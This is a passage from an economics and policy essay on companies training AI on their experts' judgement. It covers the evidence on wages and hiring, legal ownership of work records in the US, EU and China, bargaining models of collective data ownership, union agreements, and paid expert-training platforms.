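Cheaper expertise doesn't have to make workers as a group poorer. If the average inventory clerk's hours stayed the same, clerks' total pay more than doubled because there were so many more of them. The people who already had the job in 1980 lost out, but newcomers gained if the job paid better than the other work they could get.

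The copies of expert judgement that work today often do the easier part of a job, although employers most want help with hard decisions. Bridgewater's model sorts documents, which its investors find trivial, and the AI version of the human resources specialist in Shandong answers routine questions. An analyst who no longer has to sort documents is in much the same position as an accounting clerk with new software, and her pay could rise. If the model later learns to choose investments, it could affect her as computers affected inventory clerks, and her pay could fall.

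Autor and Thompson describe how Amazon's warehouse work may be changing in the opposite order. Software took most of the thinking out of the work, and robots may now take over much of the physical part. That would leave fewer jobs, but they would be more technical and better paid.

### What the best support agents taught the others

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied technical support agents at a large US software company and its contractors. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered questions from small American businesses by chat. An outside supplier fine-tuned an early GPT model on the company's past chats. The training data recorded whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the company considered that agent a top performer. During each new chat, the model suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

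A model could pick up the top agents' habits from their chats, so the agents didn't have to explain what they did differently. For example, they often asked more questions before settling on a diagnosis.

The researchers had data on 5,172 agents and 3 million chats. Most of the agents who received the assistant got it between autumn 2020 and early 2021, at different times because only two people were available to train them. The researchers could therefore compare changes in agents' work when they got the assistant with changes over the same months among agents who didn't have it yet. They also adjusted for lasting differences between agents and for improvement with experience.

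Agents solved 15% more problems an hour with the assistant, or about 0.3 more than their earlier average of 2. Managers decided who got it first, which could have distorted the comparison, but an earlier pilot with randomly chosen agents showed gains of similar size.

The least skilled fifth of agents became 36% more productive, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. The best agents solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems than before, perhaps because accepting a suggestion was easier than thinking of a better answer.

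Some of the expertise also passed to the other agents. When the software stopped working, agents who had used it still did better than they had before they got it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. Agents can take what they learned from the software to their next job, even though the supplier owns the software itself.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, and they don't mention any payment to the top agents for teaching the system. Managers told them that bonuses made up 20–40% of a typical agent's take-home pay and depended on targets such as chats per hour and the share of problems solved. Unless the company raised its targets, novices probably earned larger bonuses with the assistant. The top agents would have earned no extra bonus, because they solved no more problems per hour than before. The researchers say their results raise the question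 of whether companies should pay workers for training data.

This is direct evidence that a company can capture some of its best workers' skill and give it to the rest. That made the top agents' skill less scarce, but the study has no wage data, so it can't show whether they earned less. Nor can it show whether the company later hired more novices or fewer agents overall. The technology is six years old, and a current model could probably handle many of these chats without an agent, so novices might benefit less from a similar system today.

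### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

The support assistant made novices better at their job without making the job unnecessary. Small differences in the design of such a tool can change who benefits, as Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate with three imaginary products for aircraft mechanics. The United States has about 161,000 of these mechanics, whose median pay is $79,000. To work unsupervised, they need federal certification, which requires training or long experience.

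- The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors on a worker's hard hat to guide an untrained person through each repair. Airlines no longer have to pay for a mechanic's expertise, so pay falls even if they hire more people.
- The AMT Assistant (short for aircraft maintenance technician) suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, who sends it photographs, notes and diagnostic data. It has learned from cases that experienced mechanics dealt with. It helps all mechanics with rare faults, but it also lets juniors compete for work that used to go to their seniors.
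- AMT Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Demand for this work is growing and hardly anyone does it yet, so the newcomers take no one's job.

An airline could train the first two tools on the same repair records. The mechanics who made those records would be better off with the second tool, because its users still need to know how to repair an aircraft.

Acemoglu and colleagues sort new technologies into five types:

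| Type | Example | Effect on the value of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Uncertain: electricians do more, but the price of their work may fall |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| Automating | A robot installs the cables | Skill in installing cables loses value |
| Expertise-leveling | A sensor lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Newcomers gain, and the people who did the work before face competition |
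| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks | Electricians need new expertise, which is scarce |

The Automator is an automating technology, Liftoff creates new tasks, and the Assistant combines new tasks with expertise-leveling. Acemoglu and colleagues hold that only new tasks are clearly good for workers. Any of the five types of technology can raise output, but the four other than new-task creation do not necessarily make anyone's expertise more valuable, and automation makes some of it obsolete. New tasks increase the demand for people, and few people know how to do them at first. Labour's share of income also rises, because people rather than machines do the additional work.

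The historical evidence for this is fairly strong. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 60% of American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises research by Autor and others that found new work pays a premium because its expertise is scarce.

That premium often goes to different people from those who lost out. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and office workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that usually required more education. A new job can also be badly paid if most people can learn it quickly. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly low-paid ones in warehouses and delivery. Even Liftoff's graduates might eventually object to a Liftoff II that trained their competitors, though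 Acemoglu and colleagues worry less about that.

Their paper calls technology that makes human expertise more valuable "pro-worker". The economist Joshua Gans, co-author of *Training Your Replacement*, objects in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that they don't make clear what the term means.

One of their real examples shows why it can be hard to apply. Schneider Electric, a supplier of electrical equipment and services, has a tool that helps engineers and electricians find faults. Engineers used to read a factory's sensor data and write the maintenance reports themselves. The company trained the tool on such reports, and it now drafts them, which has reportedly halved the time they take.

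Acemoglu and colleagues classify the tool as pro-worker because engineers still correct the drafts and can take on harder problems. But a tool that helps engineers produce the same report in half the time is closer to labour-augmenting technology, which the researchers say has an uncertain effect on pay. A tool built from experienced engineers' work could also help less experienced ones compete with them. Whether the engineers gain depends on how much of the harder work is available and how many other people can now do it.

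### More output, more competitors

General-purpose AI may make many occupations easier to enter at once. A nurse practitioner could take on parts of diagnosis that used to require a doctor, and a paralegal could draft documents that used to require a lawyer. Doctors and lawyers would face more competition, but AI would also make them more productive. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) describes this as a race between productivity and scarcity.

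Suppose that customers buy about 2% more of a service when its price falls by 1%, and that AI raises each worker's output by 20%. If the number of workers grows by 10%, each worker's pay rises by about 4%, because the extra output is worth more than the fall in price. If the number of workers grows by 30%, the price falls further and pay drops by about 4%. (The numbers are invented, but the competitive labour market is like the one in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model.)

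For real occupations, Hosseini and Lichtinger had language models rate 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations. The models estimated how much expertise each task needs now, how much it would need if the worker had a capable AI assistant, and how much time AI would save. Hosseini and Lichtinger used these ratings to calculate how wages might change:

- Low-paid workers become only slightly more productive, but their wages rise because some of their colleagues move to better jobs.
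- Workers in fairly well-paid occupations become much more productive, but they also face many new competitors.
- The most expert workers gain most, because few people are close enough to their level to qualify even with AI's help.

Inequality between occupations increases overall. In a second version of the model, which includes retraining time, easier entry on its own reduces this inequality by about 9% in the long run. About 80% of that reduction happens within nine years.

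The gains at the top may not apply to an expert whose employer copies her judgement. The ratings concern a general AI assistant, but a company that trains a model on its best surgeon or fund manager is trying to reproduce expertise that very few people have. If it succeeds, many more people might be able to do the work than these ratings suggest.

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that AI reduces wage inequality. In its middle scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of a high earner's wage (above those of 90% of workers) to a low earner's (above those of only 10%) falls by 24%.

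In both models, AI narrows pay gaps when it makes jobs easier to enter. The main difference is the effect of productivity, which favours the most expert occupations in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model but barely changes relative pay in Althoff and Reichardt's. When Althoff and Reichardt add the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for less skilled workers, the pay ratio falls by only 15% and the average wage gain almost disappears. Both pairs of researchers relied on language models to assess how AI changes tasks, and those assessments are hard to check.

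Job advertisements provide a partial check on Autor and Thompson's theory. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a 2026 study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of hundreds of millions of advertisements in 39 countries. After the release of ChatGPT, advertised wages rose where AI could automate the simpler parts of a job and so raise the expertise it required, but not where AI could automate the harder parts. This fits the theory, although the study measures what AI could do in each occupation, not whether any employer had used AI to copy its experts' judgement.

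### Experience and pay since ChatGPT

Studies of actual pay and employment have the same limitation. They compare occupations by their exposure to AI, roughly the share of the work that AI could do or assist with, so they can show whether experience is losing value in exposed jobs but can't identify which employers have trained AI on their own workers' judgement.

Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, used a large US household survey from 2018 to June 2026 to compare the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the quarter least exposed. Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5% higher pay in the most exposed occupations. Afterwards, this pay premium fell by about 0.55 percentage points relative to the premium in the least exposed occupations.

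They attribute this to AI giving everyone the kind of knowledge that schools teach. If one worker has 10 units of it and another has 8, the first has 25% more. If AI gives each of them another 10 units, the totals are 20 and 18, and the first has only about 11% more.

Judgement that people learn through practice should become more valuable, because it helps them to use this knowledge and, in the model, AI doesn't supply it. Some experience also becomes obsolete, such as familiarity with old software. The data fit this account:

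| Years of experience so far | Change in what one more year adds to pay |
|---|---|
| 3 | +0.26 percentage points |
| 15 | no significant change |
| 25 | −0.12 percentage points |

The changes accumulate over a career, and those in the early years are larger, so the negative figure for 25 years doesn't mean that veterans' lead over beginners has shrunk. Added up along the researchers' estimated curve, the changes have widened the pay gap between someone with 20 years' experience and a beginner by nearly 3 percentage points. So far, AI does not seem to have made experience in general less valuable.

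A good copy of an expert would violate the model's assumption that machines don't supply practical judgement. Everyone with access to the copy would gain some of that judgement, and an expert's own judgement would give her less of an advantage, as has already happened with schooling. If such copies became common, the return to experience should start to fall early in careers too.

### Who gets hired

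Employment has changed more than pay, at least for young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed monthly records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers, and divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

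Employers created this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

Customer service is one of the occupations where employment of young people has fallen. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports from ADP data that older workers' employment in the field has stayed fairly stable or grown. Yet novices gained most from the assistant that learned from top agents. An employer can use such a tool to train new people faster or decide that it needs fewer of them. If many employers hire fewer, fewer people will acquire the judgement that companies now want to copy.

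AI may not be the main reason for the 19% gap. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and had already begun to weaken before ChatGPT's release. They also employ more graduates, and adjusting for this cuts the estimated decline in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed, from 18% to 9%. The adjustment could remove the effect of other problems graduates faced, such as disrupted education, or part of the effect of AI. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data.

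Other researchers have found little effect on exposed occupations as a whole, and the payroll data are consistent with this. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for all workers in the sample. Lambert and Schindler argued in 2026 that the spread of remote work explains much of the apparent link between AI and weaker hiring of juniors. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen applied that method as closely as ADP's records allowed and still found the link.

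The payroll data also suggest that practical judgement has kept its value. Mid-career and senior employment grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge, even after the researchers adjusted for education. They estimated tacit knowledge from factors such as required experience and on-the-job training, so this is only indirect evidence about the judgement that companies try to copy.

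Base pay has changed much less than employment. Among people who stayed with the same employer, it grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, as it did in Apollo's analysis of exposed occupations. But starting pay for older recruits rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. Wang and Wong's model predicts a similar pattern, with higher starting pay making up for lower pay later. The differences are small and could have other causes. Base pay also excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed, high-income occupations. Experts there could therefore have lost part of their premium without it showing in these data.

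## Who owns the copy, and what different ownership rules would do

In most of the wage examples so far, the employer owned the copy and could use it without the expert's agreement. Ordinary employees in the United States are in roughly that position, although nobody designed the law for recordings of how people work. If workers owned their records instead, their pay would depend heavily on whether they sold them individually or as a group.

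### What a US employer gets by default

Cullen and colleagues note that US law generally gives employees no explicit rights over the data their work generates, so employers can largely set the terms in the employment contract. For written documents, copyright law's "work for hire" doctrine treats the employer as the author of anything an employee writes within the scope of her job, unless the two agree otherwise. If the insurer asks its senior claims assessor to write a skill file explaining how she spots fraud, the insurer will normally own the file. Patents work similarly. Ajunwa (2025) explains in *AI and Captured Capital* that courts tend to find an implied duty to hand over an invention when the company hired the inventor to solve that particular problem.

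Ajunwa argues that these rules cover finished products, not the process of making them. The assessor's letter refusing a claim is a product, while a log of which photographs she opened, in what order, and what she typed and deleted before refusing it records the process. Copyright doesn't protect a procedure or method, whoever devised it. In Ajunwa's view, employers therefore can't use work for hire to claim everything they record. She calls such data "captured capital" because firms collect it with an element of coercion and can profit from using or selling it.

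The gap she identifies is real, but it doesn't obviously help the assessor. If nobody has copyright in the assessor's method, the assessor can't use copyright to stop the insurer from learning it. The insurer has the logs and the computers, so it can train a model without owning the method, unless another law or a contract prevents it.

Trade secret law is similarly lopsided. It protects valuable information that a business takes reasonable steps to keep secret, such as a list of repair shops that inflate their invoices. US courts generally let a departing employee take her general skill and experience with her, but not her employer's secrets. If the assessor moves to a rival insurer, she can therefore still use her skill at spotting suspicious invoices, but her old employer keeps a model of that skill and can treat the model as a secret. She might also struggle to extract her own contribution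 from the model. Ekelhart and colleagues describe a worker's contribution to such systems as entangled with company data and obligations to clients.

A contract can change who owns the copy. The consulting firm in Cullen and Perez-Truglia's trial offers some employees intellectual property rights in their AI agents, and they can keep those rights if they leave. But an expert has to know before she signs that ownership matters, and she needs enough bargaining power to get the clause she wants.

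### Why privacy law doesn't fill the gap

Nearly all recent data protection laws exclude workers, according to Kim and Leavitt's *Data Rights for Workers* (2026). A summary of their article in The Regulatory Review, *Regulating Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2026), says that of 19 recent state laws, only California's covers them. Workers there can find out what data their employer collects, see it, ask for it to be corrected or deleted, opt out of its sale or sharing, and limit the use of sensitive information.

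Ajunwa thinks the right to opt out of a sale implies some ownership. But an insurer that trains a model for its own use may not be selling or sharing anything, so this right may not cover the case that matters most to the assessor.

Kim and Leavitt doubt that adding workers to consumer privacy laws would achieve much. A customer can reasonably ask a shop to delete her records, but an employer needs complete personnel files. Consumer laws also exempt "de-identified" data, which Kim and Leavitt fear employers could use to watch for union organising. The same exemption could help employers copy expertise, since an insurer can remove every assessor's name from its files and still train a model on how skilled assessors decide.

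They argue more broadly that employers use data from each worker to build systems that affect everyone. They want the law to recognise a collective interest in the data, so that workers' representatives could see it and press the firm to justify collecting it.

### Europe and China

Employees in the European Union have stronger privacy rights, but these don't amount to owning a copy of their know-how. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers employees as well as customers, an employer needs a legal basis for using personal data. If the employer relies on its own "legitimate interests", the employee can object, but the employer can override the objection if it has compelling grounds. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data.

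Dubal's *Data Laws at Work* (2025) describes how governments elsewhere look to the EU for inspiration, citing the GDPR, the AI Act and a 2024 directive on platform work. Dubal thinks less highly of these laws and, according to a review in Jotwell, concludes that workplace data laws must forbid harmful forms of control, not just expose them. An assessor who learns exactly how the insurer trained a model on her files is in no better position to ask for a raise.

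German workers have something closer to a collective right. Kim and Leavitt cite German employers' duty to consult workers about planned technological changes. Where employees have elected a works council, the Works Constitution Act also requires the council's agreement before the employer introduces technology for monitoring behaviour or performance. Software that records an assessor's screen would probably count. The council wouldn't own the recordings, but it could set conditions for agreeing to them.

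In China, the Personal Information Protection Law lets employers process some personal information without consent if they need it to manage staff under lawfully adopted company rules or a collective contract. Chinese copyright law favours employees more than American law does. An employee usually keeps the copyright in what she writes for her job, while the employer has priority in using it. But for software made mainly with the employer's resources, the employer gets nearly all the rights. A skill file can contain both prose and code, so either rule might apply.

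Qian and Yu argue that the GDPR, China's privacy law and intellectual property law all miss tacit knowledge. Privacy law covers personal data and copyright covers authored works, but judgement built up through practice isn't clearly either. Hou (2026), in *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*, reports similar views among Chinese legal scholars. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, distinguishes work data, which a company may own, from the broader abilities an employee develops over the years. Zhang thinks the law may have to make companies share the proceeds if they keep profiting from copies of those abilities.

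Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University calls the subject a grey area and thinks companies and employees should settle ownership in their contracts for now. Relying on contracts favours whichever side has more bargaining power when they sign. Chen also says some companies already require employees to package their experience into AI systems, which he considers not entirely reasonable.

It is also unclear who is responsible for the copy's mistakes. Qian and Yu point out that people may take a copy's answers for the expert's own views, even though she usually can't correct them. A draft Chinese regulation on digital humans divides responsibility among technology providers, service providers, users and distribution platforms. An expert who receives a share of the income from her copy might also take on a share of the liability.

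### Three workers and four rules

Cullen and colleagues use their wage model to compare ownership rules. Suppose an insurer has three equally good assessors, who each produce 100 a year and have a bargaining weight of 0.5. The records of any one of them are enough to train a copy worth 120, which the insurer can use at all three desks. In the second year, once the copy could exist, the results are:

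| Who owns the records | Pay per worker | Total output | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the law bans recording | 50 | 300 | 150 |
| The firm | 0 | 360 | 360 |
| Each worker owns her own | 0 | 360 | 360 |
| The workers own them together | 60 | 360 | 180 |

If the firm owns the records, it can produce 120 at each desk without the assessor, so she earns nothing. (A real assessor, who has other options, would leave.)

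One might expect her to do better if she owned her records and could take them away when she refused an offer. Her pay would then be half of what the firm would lose without her and her records:

pay = 0.5 × (360 − 360) = 0

The firm loses nothing if a worker refuses to sell her records, because it expects to have her colleagues' records and one set is enough. Each colleague faces the same problem when she bargains. A higher bargaining weight wouldn't help, because there is no gain to divide. Cullen and colleagues prove that if any one set of records is enough, three or more identical workers are always worse off selling individually than if AI had never existed.

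Each sale imposes a cost on the other assessors, which economists call an externality. If all three assessors refused to sell, they would each earn 50. But once one sells, the firm no longer needs her colleagues' records or work, so they have nothing left to bargain with.

A union that owned all the records could withdraw them along with all three workers. The firm would then produce nothing, so the two sides bargain over the whole 360. The union gets half, or 60 for each member if they share equally. The firm also does better than without AI, earning 180 instead of 150.

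The firm would still much rather own the records and earn 360, so most employers are unlikely to volunteer for collective ownership. They might if workers could hide what they know at no cost. A firm that owned the records would then earn nothing in the first year and 150 in the second, as in the model's extreme case of withholding. With collective ownership, the assessors would have no reason to hide anything, and the firm would earn 150 and then 180.

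Ownership also affects which copies are worth building. With a copy worth only 60, the assessors would earn 20 each if the firm owned the records or if they sold them separately. If they bargained together, they would earn 50, the same as without AI. Output would also stay at 300, so the firm would gain nothing from the copy and would have no reason to build one just to hold down pay.

This could prevent some waste. In the Brookings (2026) version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks for which workers earn rents. They point out that a firm may even choose a technology that lowers productivity if it raises profits at workers' expense.

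### When it pays to sell alone

The same formula gives very different answers if the copy needs more than one set of records:

| What a copy worth 120 requires | Pay if each sells her own records | Pay if they bargain together |
|---|---|---|
| Any one worker's records | 0 | 60 |
| All three sets, each adding 40 | 40 | 60 |
| All three sets, useless if one is missing | 80 | 60 |

If each set adds 40 and one assessor refuses, the copy produces 80 at her desk and her colleagues produce 100 at each of theirs. The firm's output falls by 80, from 360 to 280, so she can ask for half of that 80, or 40.

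If every set of records is essential, her refusal destroys the copy and costs the firm 160, so she can ask for 80. Cullen and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that records are substitutes, but it could describe a hospital that needs the knowledge of three different specialists. Even then, selling individually might not work for long, because paying three people 80 each would leave the firm with 120. That is less than the 150 it earned before, so it would probably not build the copy.

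LPE Project's *Beyond Privacy* also finds individual property rights poorly suited to work data, but its reason looks like the opposite of Cullen and colleagues'. It describes one worker's information as nearly useless until an employer combines it with everyone else's, whereas in the three assessors' case one worker's information is all the employer needs. In both cases the worker can charge little for her records, because the employer pays only for what they add to those it already has.

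### What workers say they want

Most workers in Cullen and colleagues' 2025 survey favored individual ownership, the rule that does worst in this example. The researchers described three policies to participants who had watched the video about AI training: a ban on using work data to develop AI, a right for each worker to sell her own data, and a right for workers in the same role to sell theirs jointly. The draft's text puts support for individual ownership at about 70%, but its chart shows 63.8%. The chart shows 46.0% support for collective ownership and 45.7% for the ban. Collective ownership had the most opponents, at 16.6%.

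In the March 2026 version, workers still favoured individual ownership, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary, which gives no percentage.

These preferences weren't very strong, since most participants wouldn't give up any pay to get the policy they liked. Nearly 10% would accept a pay cut of at least 10% for individual ownership, compared with 8% for collective ownership and 6% for the ban.

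The descriptions may have influenced the answers. Individual ownership sounded simple: you decide, and your employer pays a price you both accept. Its description left out the risk that a colleague could sell first and make your data worthless, while the collective version included the need for workers to agree on how to divide the money. People might choose differently after seeing the three assessors' pay, but the survey didn't test that.

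Many workers also accept the current arrangement. Among participants who hadn't learned about AI training, half agreed that an employer that pays for their work should have the right to what they create on the job, including recordings of how they do it. Only 14% disagreed. The video about AI training raised the share who strongly disagreed from about 6% to 11%.

### Objections to collective ownership

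Experts don't all contribute equally, and Cullen and colleagues expect this to cause friction within unions. Suppose only the senior assessor's records can train the copy. If she sold alone, she would earn 80 and her two colleagues would earn nothing, so she would leave a union that paid everyone 60. But the union has 180 to share, so it could match her 80 and still pay her colleagues 50 each, which is what they earned before AI. A union can therefore stay together despite unequal contributions if its members accept unequal pay.

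They would also have to agree on what each contribution was worth. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes ways to estimate the value of data, along with trusted intermediaries to bargain for the people who produce it. One common method, the Shapley value, averages the value each person's data adds across every order in which people could have joined. If any one of the three assessors' records is enough, whoever joins first adds 120 and the others add nothing, so each is credited with 40. For a real model trained on thousands of files, these estimates take a lot of computing and can depend on the test used to measure quality.

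Employers have a claim too, because the expertise is a joint product. Ajunwa replies that the workers' labour is indispensable. The insurer's customers are also indispensable, so this doesn't settle who should own the result. A better reply is that workers can bargain without being sole owners. In Cullen and colleagues' example, the union can withhold all the records, and the firm still keeps half of the output. The customers' interests are harder to accommodate, because a claims file contains their personal information, which neither the insurer nor its assessors can freely sell.

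Data from rival insurers may be the most serious problem. The union gets 60 for each assessor because the firm has no alternative to a deal. Suppose an AI vendor offers a copy trained on other insurers' data that would be worth 60 at each desk after the vendor's fee. The firm could then produce 180 without the union or its records. The two sides would bargain over only the other 180, so each assessor's pay would fall from 60 to 30. If the vendor's copy were worth 120 at each desk, the assessors would earn nothing.

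Workers could respond by bargaining across a whole industry, so that vendors had no insurer with unprotected staff to learn from. Ajunwa's licensing proposal depends on unions that cover whole sectors. She acknowledges that no existing union represents everyone affected and that few unions operate internationally. Without such coverage, a company's staff can charge mainly for what a vendor can't learn elsewhere.

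### What unions have won

The best-known agreements come from SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union. Before its 118-day strike in 2023, some background actors had to stand in front of banks of cameras and act out emotions while a studio scanned their bodies. One told NPR that nobody explained how the studio would use her digital double. The contract that followed bars studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent, according to Cullen and colleagues. The Hollywood writers' contract of the same year did not settle whether scripts could be used to train AI, and the Writers Guild reserved the right to argue that this was unlawful.

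SAG-AFTRA then made more detailed agreements. In January 2024, it agreed terms with Replica Studios, a company that makes AI voices for video games. Developers pay performers for recording sessions, plus an amount that depends on how many lines the developers use. Developers need written consent to use old recordings, and performers can keep their voices out of new works. An April 2024 contract with the big record companies requires consent for each project that uses a copy of an artist's voice, sets minimum pay, and defines an "artist" as a human.

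The actors' 2026 film and television contract runs for four years. Union leaders say it protects against synthetic actors (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). It passed with 91.42% of the vote, though only about 19% of eligible members voted (SAG-AFTRA, 2026, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*). In October, members also approved new four-year contracts for television animation (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

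Consent works well for a star because a studio that wants her face can't use anyone else's, so she can charge for her records on her own. A background actor is more like one of the three assessors, since a studio that needs a crowd can scan whoever agrees. Minimum rates prevent actors from underbidding each other, but a studio can still buy a few scans at the minimum rate and use them many times. To compensate the people studios no longer hire, the union would have to collect a fee for each use and distribute the money, much as American musicians did with a royalty fund for recordings in the 1940s.

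Consent is also easier to enforce when people can recognise the copy. If a studio uses an actor's face without permission, viewers will recognise it. Nobody could recognise one assessor's judgement in a model trained on fifty people's files, so she would need a right to inspect the training data.

Outside entertainment, unions have mostly bargained over how employers use AI, and less over who owns what it learns:

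- Kaiser Permanente, a large US health care organisation, agreed with the Alliance of Health Care Unions to include workers' input in decisions about AI, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*.
- At Solid State Books in Washington, a contract for seven employees allows AI to enhance their work but not to replace them, as Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* reports.
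- The NewsGuild made AI central to a contract campaign at the newspaper company McClatchy. Phillips, in *WHAT WE'RE READING*, passes on a reporter's account of how the company's AI tool rewrote a colleague's article about a dog in a motorcycle sidecar and published it without his byline.

The bookshop's clause protects jobs, but the assessors in Cullen and colleagues' model keep their jobs and still lose their pay. Workers' input into AI decisions could help more if it comes early enough. The Roosevelt Institute's *Significant Decisions* stresses that people shape these systems when they choose the training data and the goals, before the software makes decisions about workers. Once the employer has trained a copy, the union can no longer threaten to withhold the records that went into it.

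### Proposals for a legal right to expertise

Most American workers have no union, so several writers want the law to give workers rights directly. One of Ajunwa's three proposals is to treat workers' data as a stake in the company, with an elected data council at each firm to bargain over how managers collect and use the data. This avoids deciding which records belong to whom, but Ajunwa worries that council members might know little about AI and settle for quick payments. A council would also need the power to keep records out of training, because one that could only give advice would leave the firm's outside option unchanged.

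She also proposes that workers in the same sector license their data jointly, with the SAG-AFTRA agreements as a model. She suggests that the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, ask its member countries to tax companies that plan to automate. The money would pay a guaranteed income to displaced workers around the world. This plan wouldn't require pricing any particular worker's records, but she admits that political support would be hard to find. It would also do nothing for experts who keep their jobs at lower pay.

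Acemoglu and colleagues call the problem "expertise theft", though they don't regard all AI training as theft. They compare it to the early years of online music piracy, when the law had not kept up with technology and artists bore the cost. They argue that few employees would willingly train an apprentice meant to replace them, yet companies now train AI on their own experts' work. They want laws that support workers' ownership of their abilities and creative output, partly because they think people will have less incentive to develop expertise if others can copy it freely.

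They don't specify whether workers should hold these rights individually or together. The Aspen Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Human Intellectual Autonomy and the Future of Work* argues for individual ownership, warning that people who can't claim some ownership of the "blueprint" of their talent may lose the economic return on it. If Cullen and colleagues are right, individual ownership would help someone with rare expertise but could leave three interchangeable assessors with nothing.

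Stronger rights for experts could also conflict with another of Acemoglu and colleagues' recommendations, which is to loosen licensing rules so that nurse practitioners with AI tools can do more of the work that doctors do now. If doctors collectively owned the expertise in those tools, they could refuse to let their new competitors use it. A right to payment without a right to refuse would prevent that, but a court or regulator would then have to set the price.

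## Experts who sell their judgement or license a copy of it

Experts who work for themselves can already set a price for their knowledge, or at least turn down an offer. Some are paid by the hour to train AI models, and a few rent out AI versions of themselves. Others discover that a company has used their name or copied their style without paying them.

### Training models by the hour

Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruits professionals to write examples for AI companies and grade their models' answers. Bloomberg found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour for such work, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

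Pay depends heavily on the platform. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median hourly rates that platforms were advertising in early December 2026:

| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
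| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some platforms recruit in countries where pay is lower, and some of the work is probably easier, but the gap is also wide among jobs open to US residents. In the category that combines law, medicine and finance, the median is $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. These are advertised rates, and people may earn less. Based on Mercor's earlier disclosures, the investment research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's experts earn more than $85 an hour on average.

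Mercor says it pays out $4 million a day. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), says the network has more than five million experts. That averages less than 80 cents each, so most of them can't be working on any given day. An expert who turns down an assignment is therefore easy to replace unless her specialism is rare.

Sacra estimates that experts receive 60–70% of what Mercor's clients pay, and the rest covers Mercor's costs and profit. In November 2026, investors valued the company at $20 billion. Two of its founders each own 21%, a stake worth $4.2 billion (Ramesh, 2026, *Indian American Mercor founders see fortunes double to $4.2 billion*).

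The experts work as independent contractors, and Mercor says it cannot turn a contract into a permanent job. Mercor's *IP Law Expert* job listing, for intellectual property lawyers, offers about $1,750 to $2,150 per completed task, and the project can end early. Mercor's contract papers include a confidentiality and inventions assignment agreement, a type of agreement that usually transfers rights in the work to the company or its client, so an expert can't expect a share of later revenue from the model.

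A 2024 version of Mercor's *Terms of service* also barred workers from working for any client Mercor had introduced them to until two years after their engagement ended. Under that rule, a lawyer whose examples proved unusually useful couldn't approach the AI company herself and ask for a better deal.

Contractors have little protection if the terms get worse. In November 2025, Mercor closed a project called Musen involving thousands of workers, then offered them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21, according to Ngo (2025), in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Workers have also sued Mercor for collecting and exposing their personal data, Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal. Mercor lost its work for Meta because of a data breach, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

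Mercor tells its experts that the work won't involve any employer's confidential information. A claims assessor could therefore sell her general skill but not her employer's secrets, just as when she changes jobs. Foody says an AI agent needs both kinds of knowledge, and Mercor now offers to help companies test and train agents on their own procedures. The assessor's employer could then buy a model that already has the general skill and train it further on its own files.

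### Is a single fee a fair price?

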